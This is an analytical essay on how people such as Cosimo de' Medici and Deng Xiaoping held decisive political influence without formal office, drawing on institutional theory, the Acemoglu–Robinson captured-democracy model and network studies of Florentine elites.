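# Decisive influence without formal office as a route to concentrated power

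## What it means to hold decisive influence without an office

Decisive influence without formal office means settling a state's important decisions, or running one of its vital functions, while someone else holds the post that legally carries that power. A person who does this may be called a kingmaker, a power behind the throne or an éminence grise. Bankers, retired rulers and friends of presidents have held such influence, and people now ask whether companies hold it when governments rely on their satellites or AI systems. This matters for constitutional design because most limits on power apply to posts, so elections and fixed terms constrain a president but not a friend who settles the president's decisions.

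A formal office is a position created by law or an organisation's rules, with defined powers and procedures for appointment and removal. De jure power is the power those rules assign to the position. De facto power is what a person has in practice, whatever the rules say. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) traces de facto power to wealth, weapons or a group's ability to act together where a larger group cannot. Many people have both kinds. A finance minister with a loyal following in parliament has more power than her job description gives her, but she is still subject to the limits of her office.

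Decisive influence is narrower than de facto power. It is the ability to settle an important decision even when the person formally entitled to make it would have decided otherwise. That person is then a nominal office-holder, at least for that decision. The person with decisive influence may hold a minor or honorary post, as long as the post does not carry the power to make the decision.

### Whose choice prevails?

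Decisive influence is defined by a counterfactual and can be tested with one. The test is whose choice prevails when the outsider and the office-holder disagree, how often, and on which decisions. In *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, Helmke and Levitsky (2003) use a similar comparison to decide whether an unwritten rule deserves study. They compare the outcomes that the same formal institutions produce with and without the rule. If the outcomes are the same, the formal rules are enough to explain them. If they differ, the unwritten rule is part of the explanation. The same comparison works with a person in place of the rule.

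An invented example shows why it matters which decisions are counted. A party donor and a prime minister discuss 200 decisions in a year and agree on 170, so an observer can't learn from those 170 who is in charge. Of the other 30, the prime minister gets her way on all 20 that concern tax and foreign policy, while the donor gets his on nine of the ten that concern who runs the police and the prosecution service. He has decisive influence over those appointments, which can protect him from arrest, but none over tax or foreign policy. Overall totals are misleading because his influence is confined to one kind of decision. He gets the result he wants in 179 of the 200 decisions, which makes him look all-powerful, but he wins only nine of the 30 disagreements, which makes him look weak.

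The test separates decisive influence from some things that resemble it. A lobbyist may win often, but a minister who turns the lobbyist down can usually make the refusal stick. Good advisers win by changing what the minister wants, and if the minister isn't persuaded, the minister's view holds. A famous person has an audience, but officials may still refuse their requests. Acemoglu and Robinson's concept of de facto power is broader because it includes lobbying. Some cases are harder to classify. A donor who funds a third of a campaign both advises and threatens, and the only way to tell which is at work is to look at what the office-holder would lose by refusing.

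Decisive influence is also hard to observe in practice, because open disagreement may be rare where control is most complete. *The Law of Constitutional Capture* (Claus, 2025) describes governments built around one leader, in which officials are rewarded for working out what would suit the leader and need few explicit orders. A record without clashes is therefore equally consistent with a harmonious government and a thoroughly subservient one. Better evidence comes from the exceptions: what happened to an official who refused, which decisions changed after a private meeting, and what the office-holder did once the outsider had died, fled or run out of money.

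### Five sources of influence

An outsider who controls appointments can fill posts with people who owe him their careers and expect to lose those careers if he turns against them. An outsider with money can pay for an office-holder's rise to power, or hold debts that only he can forgive. Force makes it dangerous to refuse the person who controls it, even if someone else has the legal right to give the orders. A confidant with access to the office-holder can decide which people and papers get through, and so shape a choice before the office-holder knows there is one to make. Someone who supplies what the state cannot replace, such as credit in a banking panic or communications in a war, can decide the outcome by continuing or stopping the supply.

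Sources of informal influence often come together, since money buys access and access leads to appointments. Supply differs from the others because a supplier can settle a matter alone by withholding what it supplies, whereas a confidant or patron has to get an office-holder to act.

### When deference becomes a rule

One person's hold over one official is a relationship that a quarrel can end. Influence is more durable when many officials treat deference as a rule. Helmke and Levitsky define informal institutions as shared rules, usually unwritten, that people create, communicate and enforce outside official channels. Enforcement is what distinguishes these rules from common habits. In an example they borrow, people take off their coats in a restaurant because they are warm, but take off their hats in church because others would disapprove if they did not. Similarly, widespread graft among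 badly paid clerks is not an informal institution, but graft that superiors organise and enforce can be one.

An unwritten rule can outweigh a constitution. Argentina's constitution gave Supreme Court justices security of tenure, yet Helmke found that they responded more regularly to the general expectation that each incoming government would stack the court than to that guarantee. But informal power is not always as durable as its reputation suggests. For much of the twentieth century, an unwritten norm let Mexico's president choose his party's candidates, and it collapsed quickly in the 1990s.

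Helmke and Levitsky classify informal institutions by whether the formal rules work in practice and whether people want the results those rules would produce. When the rules work and people want their results, informal habits such as the courtesies of the US Senate fill the gaps. Informal institutions can also substitute for formal rules that have failed, if people still want the results those rules were meant to produce. In Mexico, for example, the government and opposition settled disputed elections by private agreement until the electoral courts became credible.

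The other two types matter more here. "Competing" institutions exist where formal rules are weak and people want something the rules don't provide, so obeying one set of rules means breaking the other. Most civil servants in a study of Ghana believed they would lose standing in their communities if they put bureaucratic rules above the duty to find jobs and favours for kin. "Accommodating" institutions exist where formal rules work, and people who dislike the results follow the letter of the rules but violate their spirit. The coalition that governed Chile after the dictator Augusto Pinochet inherited a very strong presidency that it could not weaken by amendment, so its leaders shared power through private arrangements. Few would call that an abuse, and informal influence can restrain an office-holder as well as take real power away from an office.

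Stricter enforcement makes competing arrangements harder to sustain, as federal enforcement did with the Jim Crow system of racial subordination in the American South. It does little against accommodating arrangements, because nobody is breaking a rule. Countering those requires changing the formal rules.

### What office-based checks need before they can operate

An office-based check is a limit attached to a position. Each of the main checks needs an identified position and a defined act or event to trigger it.

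| Check | How it works | Position it needs | Act or event it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Voters keep or replace the holder | A post on the ballot | A vote at a set time or after a dissolution |
| Confirmation | A legislature accepts or rejects a nominee | A post for which the law requires approval | A nomination |
| Term limits | The law bars the holder from staying on or standing again | A post with a countable term | The end of the last permitted term |
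| Impeachment | A legislature brings charges, and a conviction removes the holder | A post within reach of the impeachment power | Conduct that counts as a ground for removal |
| Disclosure | The holder reports assets and interests, so that others can spot conflicts | A post on the list of those who must file | Entry into the post, a new interest or a reporting date |

These checks cannot be applied directly to a person without an office, who has no nomination to reject and no term to count. They still apply to the nominal office-holder, but whether removing that office-holder ends the influence depends largely on its source. If a confidant's power rests on the trust of one president, voting out or impeaching that president ends it. If it rests on money or an irreplaceable service, it survives the president's removal because the next president depends on the same person.

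Criminal law can apply directly to someone who holds no office, but it requires a defined act, such as a bribe or a threat. Refusing to lend money or sell a service is ordinarily neither. Some statutes instead use a control test to place duties on whoever in fact directs an organisation, with or without a title.

### Shadow systems

The table is based on the assumption that the people who operate the checks want to use them. James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, relied on ambitious officials to defend the powers of their own institutions against encroachment by the others. Claus asks why officials in so many countries have not done so.

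Claus argues that a legal system holds together because its officials share a test for what counts as law and who counts as a leader, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the rule of recognition. Officials follow this test largely because they expect other officials to follow it, so it can shift when their expectations do. A leader can change those expectations by handing out favours, frightening some people, and letting it be known that careers depend on pleasing him. Each official who sees colleagues beginning to defer concludes that it is safe to do the same, which gives the next official one more reason to defer. Eventually the formal institutions still meet, vote and issue judgments, but their members follow what Claus calls a shadow system. Keeping the old institutions lets the leader go on claiming to govern by the will of the people.

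According to Claus, officials stay in line because they expect future rewards and punishments and believe that everybody else is responding to them too. Gratitude for past favours is too weak to produce this result. Henry II of England made Thomas Becket archbishop, and Becket then defied him.

For the same reason, blocking one route is seldom enough. Suppose a chief executive wants immunity from prosecution. A constitutional amendment or a statute would provide it. If neither passes, the executive can appoint judges who interpret existing law in the executive's favor, or strip the courts of jurisdiction over such cases.

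Claus's account applies only partly to people with no office at all. The leaders he discusses, Vladimir Putin and Viktor Orbán among them, mostly held the top executive post, and he treats its powers to hire, fire, spend and command as the tools a leader uses to build a shadow system. An outsider has to get the use of those powers from someone else. Claus does allow that a constitution's text can misdescribe who leads, so that the officers it names are puppets to varying degrees, and he gives Stalin's Soviet constitution of 1936 as the example. But his account explains how checks lose their force better than it explains how a private person first gets into a position to weaken them.

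Claus's remedy is to put several people at the top of the executive, as in Switzerland, because a single leader gives wavering officials an obvious person to rally to. That could make capture from inside harder, but it would help much less against an outsider who could choose every member of the council.

### Why changing the rules may not change who controls

After the American Civil War, the South's former slaves gained the vote, but large plantations and low-wage, coerced labour persisted because the landed elite used disenfranchisement, intimidation and violence to make up for the legal power it had lost. Acemoglu and Robinson built a model of how this can happen. In its background paper for the 2024 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cites the model as part of the laureates' work on institutional persistence and change.

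The model has an elite of $M$ people and many more citizens. In each period the two sides contest control, and the winner chooses both the economic institutions (free or repressed labour markets) and the next period's political regime. Each elite member can spend an amount $\theta$ on de facto power, for example by bribing officials or capturing a party, and each unit of spending yields $\phi$ units of power. Citizens could spend too, but in equilibrium they do not, because each citizen stands to gain much less than each elite member. The citizens' power has a random part $\omega$, which reflects how well they happen to organise that period, and in a democracy they also get a fixed bonus $\eta$, which is their de jure advantage.

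The elite wins when its power is at least as great as the citizens'. Write $F$ for the cumulative distribution of $\omega$. The elite's chance of control is then

$$p_N = F(\phi M\theta_N) \quad\text{without democracy, and}\quad p_D = F(\phi M\theta_D - \eta) \quad\text{with it.}$$

Each member goes on spending until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs, which is 1. What it brings in is $\phi$, times the density $f$ (the amount by which a little more power raises the chance of winning), times the stake $S$. The stake is one member's gain from control: the extra income now, plus the discounted value of starting the next period outside democracy. It is the same whichever regime the contest takes place in. So

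$$\phi\, f(\phi M\theta_N)\, S = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi\, f(\phi M\theta_D - \eta)\, S = 1.$$

The two densities must therefore be equal. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that $f$ has a single peak, and a member's best choice lies on the falling side of it, since on the rising side each further unit would buy more than the last and spending would continue. On the falling side the curve takes each height only once. The quantities in brackets must then be equal as well, which gives

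$$\theta_D = \theta_N + \frac{\eta}{\phi M}, \qquad p_D = p_N.$$

The elite spends just enough extra to cancel the citizens' bonus.

In an invented example, ten elite members each have a stake of 100, with $\phi = 1$ and $\eta = 20$. A net power of 30 gives the elite a 70% chance of control, and at that point one more unit would add one percentage point. That point is worth 1% of 100, or 1, to each member, the same as the unit spent, so members stop there. Without democracy, each member spends 3, for a total of 30. With democracy, each spends 5, for a total of 50, which leaves a net power of 30 after subtracting the citizens' bonus of 20. The elite's chance of control is 70% in both cases, so democracy makes the elite spend 20 more units but gains the citizens nothing in economic institutions.

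Acemoglu and Robinson present exact cancellation as a special case. It requires the elite's spending to work equally well in both regimes. If $\phi$ falls to 0.8 under democracy and, for simplicity, the stake stays at 100, members stop where one more unit of power adds 1.25 percentage points instead of 1. On the falling side of the curve, that point lies below 30, so the elite's chance of control drops below 70%. This partial offset is the model's general result when democracy makes the elite's spending less effective. Exact cancellation also fails if each further unit of spending costs more than the one before, and it may fail if democracy helps citizens in some way other than a fixed addition to their power.

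A large enough bonus can make democracy permanent. If $\eta$ exceeds anything the citizens could lose through bad luck, an elite that spends nothing has no chance of control, and a small contribution from one member does not change that. Spending nothing can then be an equilibrium. The old equilibrium may also survive, and which of the two a country ends up in may depend on what people expect. Below that threshold, a larger bonus can make elite control more likely. This happens in the special case of equal effectiveness, because the elite gains more from avoiding a democracy that is worse for it.

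Acemoglu and Robinson also consider a democracy that is harder to overthrow than to influence. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the elite gets its preferred economic institutions more often than it would without democracy, an outcome they call captured democracy. Elections continue and citizens keep some benefits from them, but the elite decides the questions it cares about most.

All this shows what can happen but does not measure how often it does. The model also concerns a class defending its income, which is quite different from a single banker or confidant. One of its results is more relevant to such people. In the equal-effectiveness case, members of a smaller elite each spend more and the elite is more likely to keep control, partly because each member's share of the gains is larger.

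The model is most useful for sorting remedies. Stronger voting rights raise $\eta$. Acemoglu and Robinson recommend combining democratic reform with measures that change the model's other terms. These measures either make elite spending less effective, for example by preventing local violence or the capture of parties, or shrink the gains from control. They contrast the South after 1865, where the landed elite kept its means of controlling politics, with England after 1688, where Parliament gained power and reformers also abolished trading monopolies. Most of the checks in the table above, like voting rights, act on de jure power. Limits on private money in politics, or a second supplier for a service the state cannot do without, would act on the sources of the influence.

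## Cosimo de' Medici: control over who could hold office in Florence

Cosimo de' Medici (1389–1464) was a banker who dominated the republic of Florence for the last thirty years of his life. He held its highest office for three two-month terms. *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993) reports that his only other state service was about a year among the officials who handled the city's emergency borrowing and a few commissions on war and the public debt. Foreign princes nevertheless took their business to his house, which annoyed the Florentine officials they bypassed.

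The republic limited office-holding more strictly than most modern states do. Cosimo and his allies left nearly all of these limits in place and focused on the earlier step of deciding who was eligible for office.

### The rules and what they were meant to prevent

The Signoria, the governing board, consisted of eight priors and a Gonfalonier of Justice, who headed it. All nine served for two months, so 54 seats had to be filled each year. The Signoria proposed laws and discussed them with two advisory colleges, and larger citizen councils then voted on some of them.

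Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, the companion to a database of Florence's office-holders, describes how the city filled its offices. First, in the scrutiny, a special commission voted on the names of guild members. Officials put slips with the names of those who passed into leather bags and kept them under lock in the church of Santa Croce. Every two months they carried the bags to the city hall and drew names in front of the Signoria and the colleges. A man whose name was drawn could not take his seat if he had served too recently, had a close relative in office, owed taxes or was under age. Officials kept drawing until every seat was filled.

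Many names entered for office never led to a seat. *Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) reproduces a 1431 name slip for Zanobi Strozzi, who was then 19 and too young to serve. His name was drawn for one of the highest offices only once, in March 1472, and he did not take the seat.

Padgett and Ansell write that the system was meant to make it hard for any one faction to consolidate control. Two-month terms gave nobody time to entrench himself, and the ban on recent holders stopped him from coming straight back. The ban on relatives kept a family from filling several seats at once or passing one between brothers. Choosing officeholders by lot prevented patrons from promising posts and candidates from buying them. The tax rule kept people who owed the city money out of office. Other rules reserved two of the eight priors' seats for the minor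 guilds, gave each quarter of the city two seats, and excluded the magnates, old noble clans with a record of violence.

Who held office depended on which names were in the bags, and rulers before Cosimo had already tried to control them. Officials called accoppiatori sometimes preselected candidates as early as the 1340s. From about 1387, three of the eight priors, half of those from the major guilds, were drawn from a small separate bag reserved for men the regime trusted. Brown University's data suggest that someone chose those names carefully, since officials had to draw fewer of them before finding a man who could serve.

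### Why the lot endangered whoever ruled

In September 1433 the ruling group, led by Rinaldo degli Albizzi, had Cosimo arrested and banished. The group did not control the bags of candidates' names well enough to purge them, and a year later the draw produced a Signoria with too many Medici supporters. The new Signoria called a general assembly of citizens, which approved an emergency commission, or *balìa*. The commission met on 28 September 1434, recalled Cosimo the next day and then exiled Rinaldo.

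A hypothetical example shows how exposed the Albizzi group was. Suppose officials draw all nine members from one large bag, and 40% of the names in it belong to the opposition. The opposition wins five or more seats in about 27% of draws. With six draws a year, the chance of at least one opposition majority within the year is 84%. Purging the bag until only 20% of the names belong to the opposition cuts that yearly chance to 11%. But the city ideally held a scrutiny only every five years, and over the thirty draws in that period the chance rises to 45%.

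So choosing officials by lot for short terms checked the Albizzi's power, and one unlucky draw was enough to end their regime. Anyone who meant to rule for decades could not leave the draw to chance.

### How the Medici controlled the draw

Ricciardelli (2015), in *La repressione del dissenso a Firenze nell'età di Cosimo de' Medici*, quotes the historian Andrea Zorzi's outline of the process after 1434. A general assembly, or sometimes just the ordinary councils, gave an emergency commission full powers over stated matters. The commission used these powers to order a new scrutiny and appoint accoppiatori, who then picked the Signoria *a mano*, "by hand", and controlled appointments to the other main offices.

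Each step made the next one easier. The emergency commission could change electoral practice without a separate vote on each change. A fresh scrutiny let the regime's friends decide who was eligible, and the accoppiatori decided which of the eligible men had a real chance of serving. Selecting names by hand removed any remaining luck. The two-month terms continued, but they now limited the nominal office-holders much more than the people who chose them. The short terms even helped the Medici, who could use the 54 seats a year to reward many followers without giving any of them time to build a following of his own. The ban on relatives serving together did little to hinder the Medici either, since it covered a man's close family but not his business partners.

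Controlling a ruling party's list of candidates could give someone similar influence today, which is one reason the Georgian billionaire Bidzina Ivanishvili is of interest.

Historians differ over how much of this was new. According to Ricciardelli, Dale Kent argues that the Medici inherited a working system of power from the Albizzi and adapted it, while Nicolai Rubinstein, author of *The Government of Florence under the Medici*, held that Cosimo substantially changed the republic's electoral practice but left its constitutional order alone. The registers of the draw give Kent some support. They list no names for the Signorie chosen in October 1433 and October 1434, only a note that the priorate is missing. Brown University suggests that someone may have handpicked both instead of drawing names by lot. The first took office while Cosimo was in exile, so the Albizzi may have used this device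 a year before he did. Rubinstein's case rests on what the Medici did with these devices over the following decades.

Exile permanently kept opponents out of the bags from which officeholders' names were drawn. After 1434 the regime gave new powers to the Eight of Guard, a police magistracy that had previously had to consult the city's judges. The Eight kept a register of opponents whom the government had confined to places outside the city. Ricciardelli found that nobody on it had been accused of a crime and that the executive had sentenced them directly, without trial. An exile who broke his confinement in effect admitted guilt, and the authorities could then seize his property, imprison him or execute him. Later sentences went further, and Rubinstein thought that many amounted to disqualification from politics for life. Cosimo seldom relied on execution. There were more than nine executions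 a year between 1420 and 1434 and about four a year between 1445 and 1454, according to Zorzi's figures, which Ricciardelli reports.

Much of this appeared lawful because an assembly or council had granted the powers. In Helmke and Levitsky's terms, it was closest to an accommodating arrangement, so stricter enforcement of the two-month term would have changed nothing.

### Loans and taxes

Citizens wanted Medici protection partly for financial reasons. Wars with Milan and Lucca between 1424 and 1433 brought taxes heavy enough to destroy family fortunes. Neighbours took turns in the local offices that assessed one another's taxes, so a household's best hope of relief was a friend among the assessors or a patron with influence over them.

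The political use of taxation in Florence was older than Medici rule. *Patronage, Citizenship, and the Stalled Emergence of the Modern State* opens with a letter of 1409 in which Donato Acciaiuoli, a Florentine official, appeals to an "intimate friendship" with a man who had the power to reduce forced loans. Taxes could also be a punishment. Giovanni Morelli, who had married into the disgraced Alberti family, complained of twenty years of assessments meant to ruin him. Tax debtors could not take office, so a man given a hostile assessment could lose his seat as well as his money.

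These two examples predate Cosimo, so they are evidence that he could have used this weapon, but only weak evidence that he did. The evidence about his position is clearer. Ricciardelli says that control of the accoppiatori gave the Medici a say over the main fiscal offices as well as the political ones.

Cosimo's lending is better documented. During the wars he put much of his bank's money into the city's short-term debt, and the city rewarded him with a seat on the board that managed it. His supporters continued to dominate the board after he left. The loans paid above-average returns, so he may have profited while his rivals, whose wealth was harder to turn into cash, faced ruin. When Florence survived, he looked like its financial saviour.

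### The party behind the bags

The Medici needed a large, disciplined following to fill so many seats with reliable people. Padgett and Ansell studied how they built one. They identified 215 families in the political elite, counting everyone with the same surname as one family. Kent's 1978 book on the rise of the Medici provided data on ties for 92 of these families. Padgett and Ansell coded nine kinds of tie: marriage, trade, partnership, bank employment, property, personal loans, patronage, friendship and standing surety for an exile. They recorded 539 ties, including 161 marriages.

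The Medici and their rivals, whom historians call the oligarchs, were about equally rich. Median family wealth was 20,874 florins on the Medici side and 21,053 among the oligarchs, compared with 9,052 among neutral families. The Medici side also had plenty of old families, and the main difference was that the oligarchs had almost no new ones. These data do not support the contemporary view that the Medici led "new men", families recently admitted to office, against the old rich. According to a review of *A History of Florence, 1200-1575* in Reviews in History, Rubinstein's book on Medici government also pointed to the limits of explaining Florentine politics by class.

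Marriage and business ties predicted loyalty to the Medici much better than wealth did. Padgett and Ansell grouped the 92 families by these ties, leaving out friendship and patronage because those are too close to party membership itself. In one of these groups, the families had regular links to the rest of the elite only through the Medici, and 93% of them joined the Medici party.

The Medici also kept two kinds of follower apart. They married into old families in other parts of the city and did business with new men near home. Only 14% of their marriages were within their own quarter, compared with 36% for four leading oligarch families. But 59% of their economic ties were within the quarter, compared with 31% for the oligarch families. With one exception, they did not do business with the followers they married. The old families looked down on the new men and seldom met them, so the two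 halves of the party would have found it hard to combine against its leaders.

#### A small example of betweenness

Betweenness measures how often one family lies on the shortest path between two others. For a family $v$ among $n$ families, it is

$$B(v)=\frac{2}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{s<t}\frac{g_{st}(v)}{g_{st}},$$

where $g_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between families $s$ and $t$, and $g_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. The sum covers every pair that leaves out $v$, and a pair with no path between them adds nothing. The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

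Suppose four families, A, B, C and D, are each tied only to the Medici. All six pairs of these followers are connected only through the Medici, who therefore score 6/6, or 1, while each follower scores 0. If A and B intermarry, they can reach each other directly, and the Medici's score falls to 5/6. If the five families instead form a ring, each lies on the shortest path between only one pair of the others and scores 1/6.

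A network's centralisation is the average gap between the highest family's score and each other family's score. It is 1 for the first pattern, 5/6 after the marriage and 0 for the ring.

Padgett and Ansell publish this figure for each party and give no score for the Medici or any other single family.

| Ties within the party | Medici party | Oligarchs |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 0.362 | 0.184 |
| Economic, including personal loans | 0.429 | 0.198 |

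The Medici party was about twice as centralised as its rival on both measures, though far from the maximum of 1. Part of the shortfall probably comes from measuring marriage and business separately. For example, if the Medici have marriage ties to A and B and business ties to C and D, they connect only one of the six pairs in each network and score 1/6 in both. In the combined network they connect all six pairs and score 1. The separation between marriage and business ties that strengthened the Medici therefore lowers their score in each separate network.

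The sources may bias the evidence in the other direction. Kent identified Medici partisans mainly from letters to and from the family, and oligarchs from lists of people exiled after 1434. Her method would tend to find Medici followers who dealt with the family directly, which could account for some of the network's star shape. Padgett and Ansell say they know of no bias in her selection of ties among partisans.

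#### From network to control

The confrontation of September 1434 fits the pattern. Rinaldo degli Albizzi told his supporters to bring their troops to a square so that they could seize the city hall. Only some came, and they looked around, consulted one another and began to drift away while Rinaldo tried to raise more men. The Medici side quickly sent its people to protect the Signoria, although Cosimo was in Venice, and no battle followed. (The article dates this to 1433, which must be a slip, since Cosimo was recalled within days.) The oligarchs each heard conflicting advice because they had many ties to one another and several families with a claim to lead, while Medici followers had only one family to listen to.

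Padgett and Ansell argue that Cosimo's enemies created much of this network and that he did not design it. After a workers' revolt in 1378, the victorious old families refused to marry patricians who had sided with the rebels, which left those patricians isolated. In the 1420s a few oligarchs began to marry into the Medici again, so only the Medici had marriages on both sides of the divide. During the wars the other old families united against the new men, who turned to the Medici for help with their taxes. The earliest evidence of coordinated Medici interference in elections dates from 1427.

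Cosimo's manner suited this position. He almost never made a public speech, let others propose what he wanted and gave petitioners vague answers. Padgett and Ansell call this "robust action", meaning moves that different people can interpret differently and that leave the person making them free to change course. It also makes his intentions very hard to recover, because the record would look much the same whether or not he was concealing a plan. The claim that he had no grand design is therefore less certain than the findings about marriage and trade.

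### How long the control lasted

Medici control varied over time. According to Brown University, accoppiatori played an important part in elections under the Medici, but not continuously. In August 1458, when Cosimo was old and frail, his ally Luca Pitti used the post of Gonfalonier to carry out a coup in Cosimo's name. The regime banished leading citizens and drove many others out of government. Cosimo evidently needed an ally in office to defend his position.

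Cosimo's influence passed to his son Piero in 1464, his grandson Lorenzo in 1469 and Lorenzo's son, another Piero, in 1492. Florentines did not vote on the succession because the family's power was not tied to a formal office, which also meant that opponents had no post from which to remove a Medici. In 1478 conspirators linked to the Pazzi family tried to kill Lorenzo and his brother Giuliano in the cathedral. Giuliano died and Lorenzo survived. Two years later a new Council of Seventy took over some of the Signoria's powers, probably in response. The abstract of *Crise, pouvoirs d'exception et assise d'une domination* (2023) attributes the family's long dominance, which lasted from 1434 to 1494, to emergency commissions and its hold on the electoral lists.

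Medici control ended after Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494. The younger Piero handled the crisis badly, and the Florentines expelled him in November. His opponents rebuilt the system by the family's own method, an assembly followed by an emergency commission. In December the commission created a Great Council of more than 3,000 members, open to men who had been drawn for the highest offices or whose close relatives had. From May 1495 this council suspended selection by lot and filled offices through electors, who could not hold those offices themselves.

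The new system removed the Medici from government, but Rubinstein, as Reviews in History summarises him, found that the elite kept a decisive voice under the supposedly popular government. The Medici returned to power in September 1512.

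## Deng Xiaoping and the power of retired leaders

Deng Xiaoping (1904–1997) dominated Chinese politics from late 1978 until his health failed in the mid-1990s. In those years he never headed the Communist Party, the government or the state. Like Cosimo, he chose other people to hold the top offices. But for most of the period he also commanded the army through a formal post.

### Two periods, with and without an office

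Hu Yaobang, Zhao Ziyang and then Jiang Zemin served as general secretary, the party's top post. Deng chaired the Central Military Commission, which controls the army, from June 1981, according to Military Wiki's *Deng Xiaoping*. He also sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's small top leadership group, until 1987. That November he left the Central Committee, and a party congress changed the party constitution so he could keep the military chair, as *Deng, Other Leaders, Leave Party Posts* in the Los Angeles Times reported.

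Deng gave up the chair of the party's military commission on 9 November 1989. He continued to head the state's military commission, which had much the same members, until the legislature accepted his resignation on 21 March 1990, according to *Deng Quits China Post* (Los Angeles Times, 1990). This was his last post that carried real power.

Deng was still the army's commander when it crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, so accounts that say he had already retired are wrong. A record of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's visit, on the Marxists Internet Archive, lists Deng as chairman of both military commissions on 16 May. He therefore used troops under the authority of his office, but the military chair carried no power to make or unmake general secretaries, so his power to do that came from outside the office.

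### How Deng prevailed in the 1980s

Deng's standing with the generals had helped him reach the top. When Mao Zedong died in 1976, his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, headed the party, the government and the military. The historian Joseph Torigian, interviewed in Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is*, argues that Deng and Hua differed little over policy, and that Deng won because of his revolutionary record, his control of the military and his readiness to manipulate ambiguous rules. Hua's allies urged him to fight back, but he chose not to put the party through another struggle.

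Deng did not fully control the army. In 1982 army leaders openly challenged him, and his concessions on personnel gave generals a third of the seats on the new Politburo. In 1985 ten Politburo members resigned, six of them military men, and younger Deng allies replaced many veterans, according to *China Shakes Up Party Leadership* in the Los Angeles Times. That year Deng also used a special Party Representative Meeting, a party congress in all but name, to bring younger people into the Central Committee. The political scientist Joseph Fewsmith notes in *Balances, Norms and Institutions* (2021) that this meeting followed no known institutional rule.

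Seniority also counted in a party that ranked people by when they had joined and what they had done in the revolution. But Chen Yun, the leading conservative, was senior to Deng, so seniority alone can't explain Deng's position. Chen joined the party's provisional Politburo in 1931, and Deng entered the Politburo only in 1945. Fewsmith points to Deng's military and foreign-policy experience, which Chen lacked. Torigian adds that many veterans believed the party could not survive without one recognised leader, so they carried out Deng's decisions even when they strongly disagreed with them.

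Much of the evidence on how Deng's influence worked day to day comes from Zhao Ziyang, who taped a memoir under house arrest. Zhao had reason to resent Deng, and he admitted that he often didn't know what was happening behind the scenes. Fewsmith observes in *What Zhao Ziyang Tells Us about Elite Politics in the 1980s* that Deng worked at home and summoned people there. The memoir records only one visit by Deng to the leadership compound, to preside over a formal Politburo meeting. According to Torigian, the Standing Committee did not meet because Deng did not want to give other elders a chance to speak.

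Fewsmith finds no obvious instance in the memoir of Deng giving way to other leaders against his own preference, but in one episode they gave way to him. In 1987 Deng ordered that Deng Liqun, a conservative ideologist and no relation, should stop running propaganda work. Chen Yun and Li Xiannian, two of the most powerful elders, replied that Deng Liqun was a good person, but they could not oppose Deng directly. Open disagreements like this one make it possible to identify who has decisive influence.

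Deng did not decide everything. Zhao, as premier, could not choose the head of the State Planning Commission, and Hu Yaobang could not control the Propaganda Department, because conservatives dominated both. Fewsmith reads these arrangements as a balance of power between Deng and Chen. It is unclear whether Deng could have overridden Chen on such appointments but preferred not to, or would have failed had he tried.

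### Two dismissals and a secret decision

Deng thought Hu Yaobang too lenient towards "bourgeois liberalization", the party's term for Western-style political ideas. He sent Hu warnings through intermediaries in 1984 and 1985, but Hu ignored them. After student protests in December 1986, Deng and other elders forced Hu to resign following several meetings at Deng's house, according to The Diplomat's *The End of Senior Politics in China*. Chen Yun repeatedly raised the legality of the January 1987 meeting called to criticise Hu, but in Fewsmith's reading, Deng cared only about the outcome.

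When Deng left the Central Committee that November, the new committee secretly decided at its first meeting that the leadership should turn to him on all big questions. Zhao, by then general secretary, told Gorbachev about the decision on 16 May 1989. Gorbachev later published the exchange in his memoirs, the source of *Excerpts from Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and Zhao Ziyang* (1989).

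The decision gave Deng power that was neither fully formal nor fully informal. A formal party body adopted the decision, but it didn't create an office for him. Zhao mentioned no time limit or way to withdraw it. His wording also leaves open whether the leaders had to obey Deng or only consult him. Because the party did not publish the decision, outsiders could not hold Deng responsible for what he decided under it.

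Zhao made his disclosure during the Tiananmen protests, and it pointed to Deng as the man responsible. On 28 May Zhao wrote to Deng that he had meant to protect Deng's image, since Deng was nominally only the military chairman. He got no reply, according to the 8964 Museum. Zhao had also opposed using the army. In late June the Central Committee met to deal with him and confirm Jiang Zemin, whom the elders had already picked, as his replacement. Zhao remained under house arrest until he died in 2005.

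Both general secretaries, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, could be removed through a formal procedure, and both were. That procedure did not constrain Deng, who used it to replace the men who nominally led the party.

### The southern tour of 1992

Deng told Japanese visitors in November 1989 that "retirement must be genuine," the Los Angeles Times reported in *Deng Tells Visitors It's All Over*. But just over two years later, he publicly threatened the sitting general secretary.

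After 1989 many conservatives blamed economic reform for the unrest. Jiang Zemin used their language in a 1991 speech on class struggle, and observers feared that he would turn against the market economy. In early 1992 Deng toured the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone, where the party had tried out market reforms, and warned that whoever refused to reform would step down. A year later Jiang announced that reform and opening up must not change for a long time. The Diplomat describes this as Deng's last demonstration of his influence.

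The episode is a good test because Deng no longer held a party or military post, he publicly disagreed with Jiang, who held both, and policy moved Deng's way. It is less clear how much resistance Deng overcame. Jiang was new and weak, and owed his position partly to Chen Yun and Li Xiannian. He may have had no firm policy of his own and followed whichever elder pressed him harder.

Deng also kept his power over appointments. The brothers Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing had built strong support in the army and shut Jiang out of it. A November 1989 cable from the US Department of Defense (1989) described Yang Shangkun as one of the most powerful figures in modern Chinese politics. Deng purged both brothers after the 1992 party congress. According to Fewsmith, Jiang could begin to build his own military support only after the purge. Deng also chose Hu Jintao, then 49, as Jiang's eventual successor.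 These decisions are stronger evidence of influence without office than the tour, because Deng changed the army's leadership after giving up all formal authority over it.

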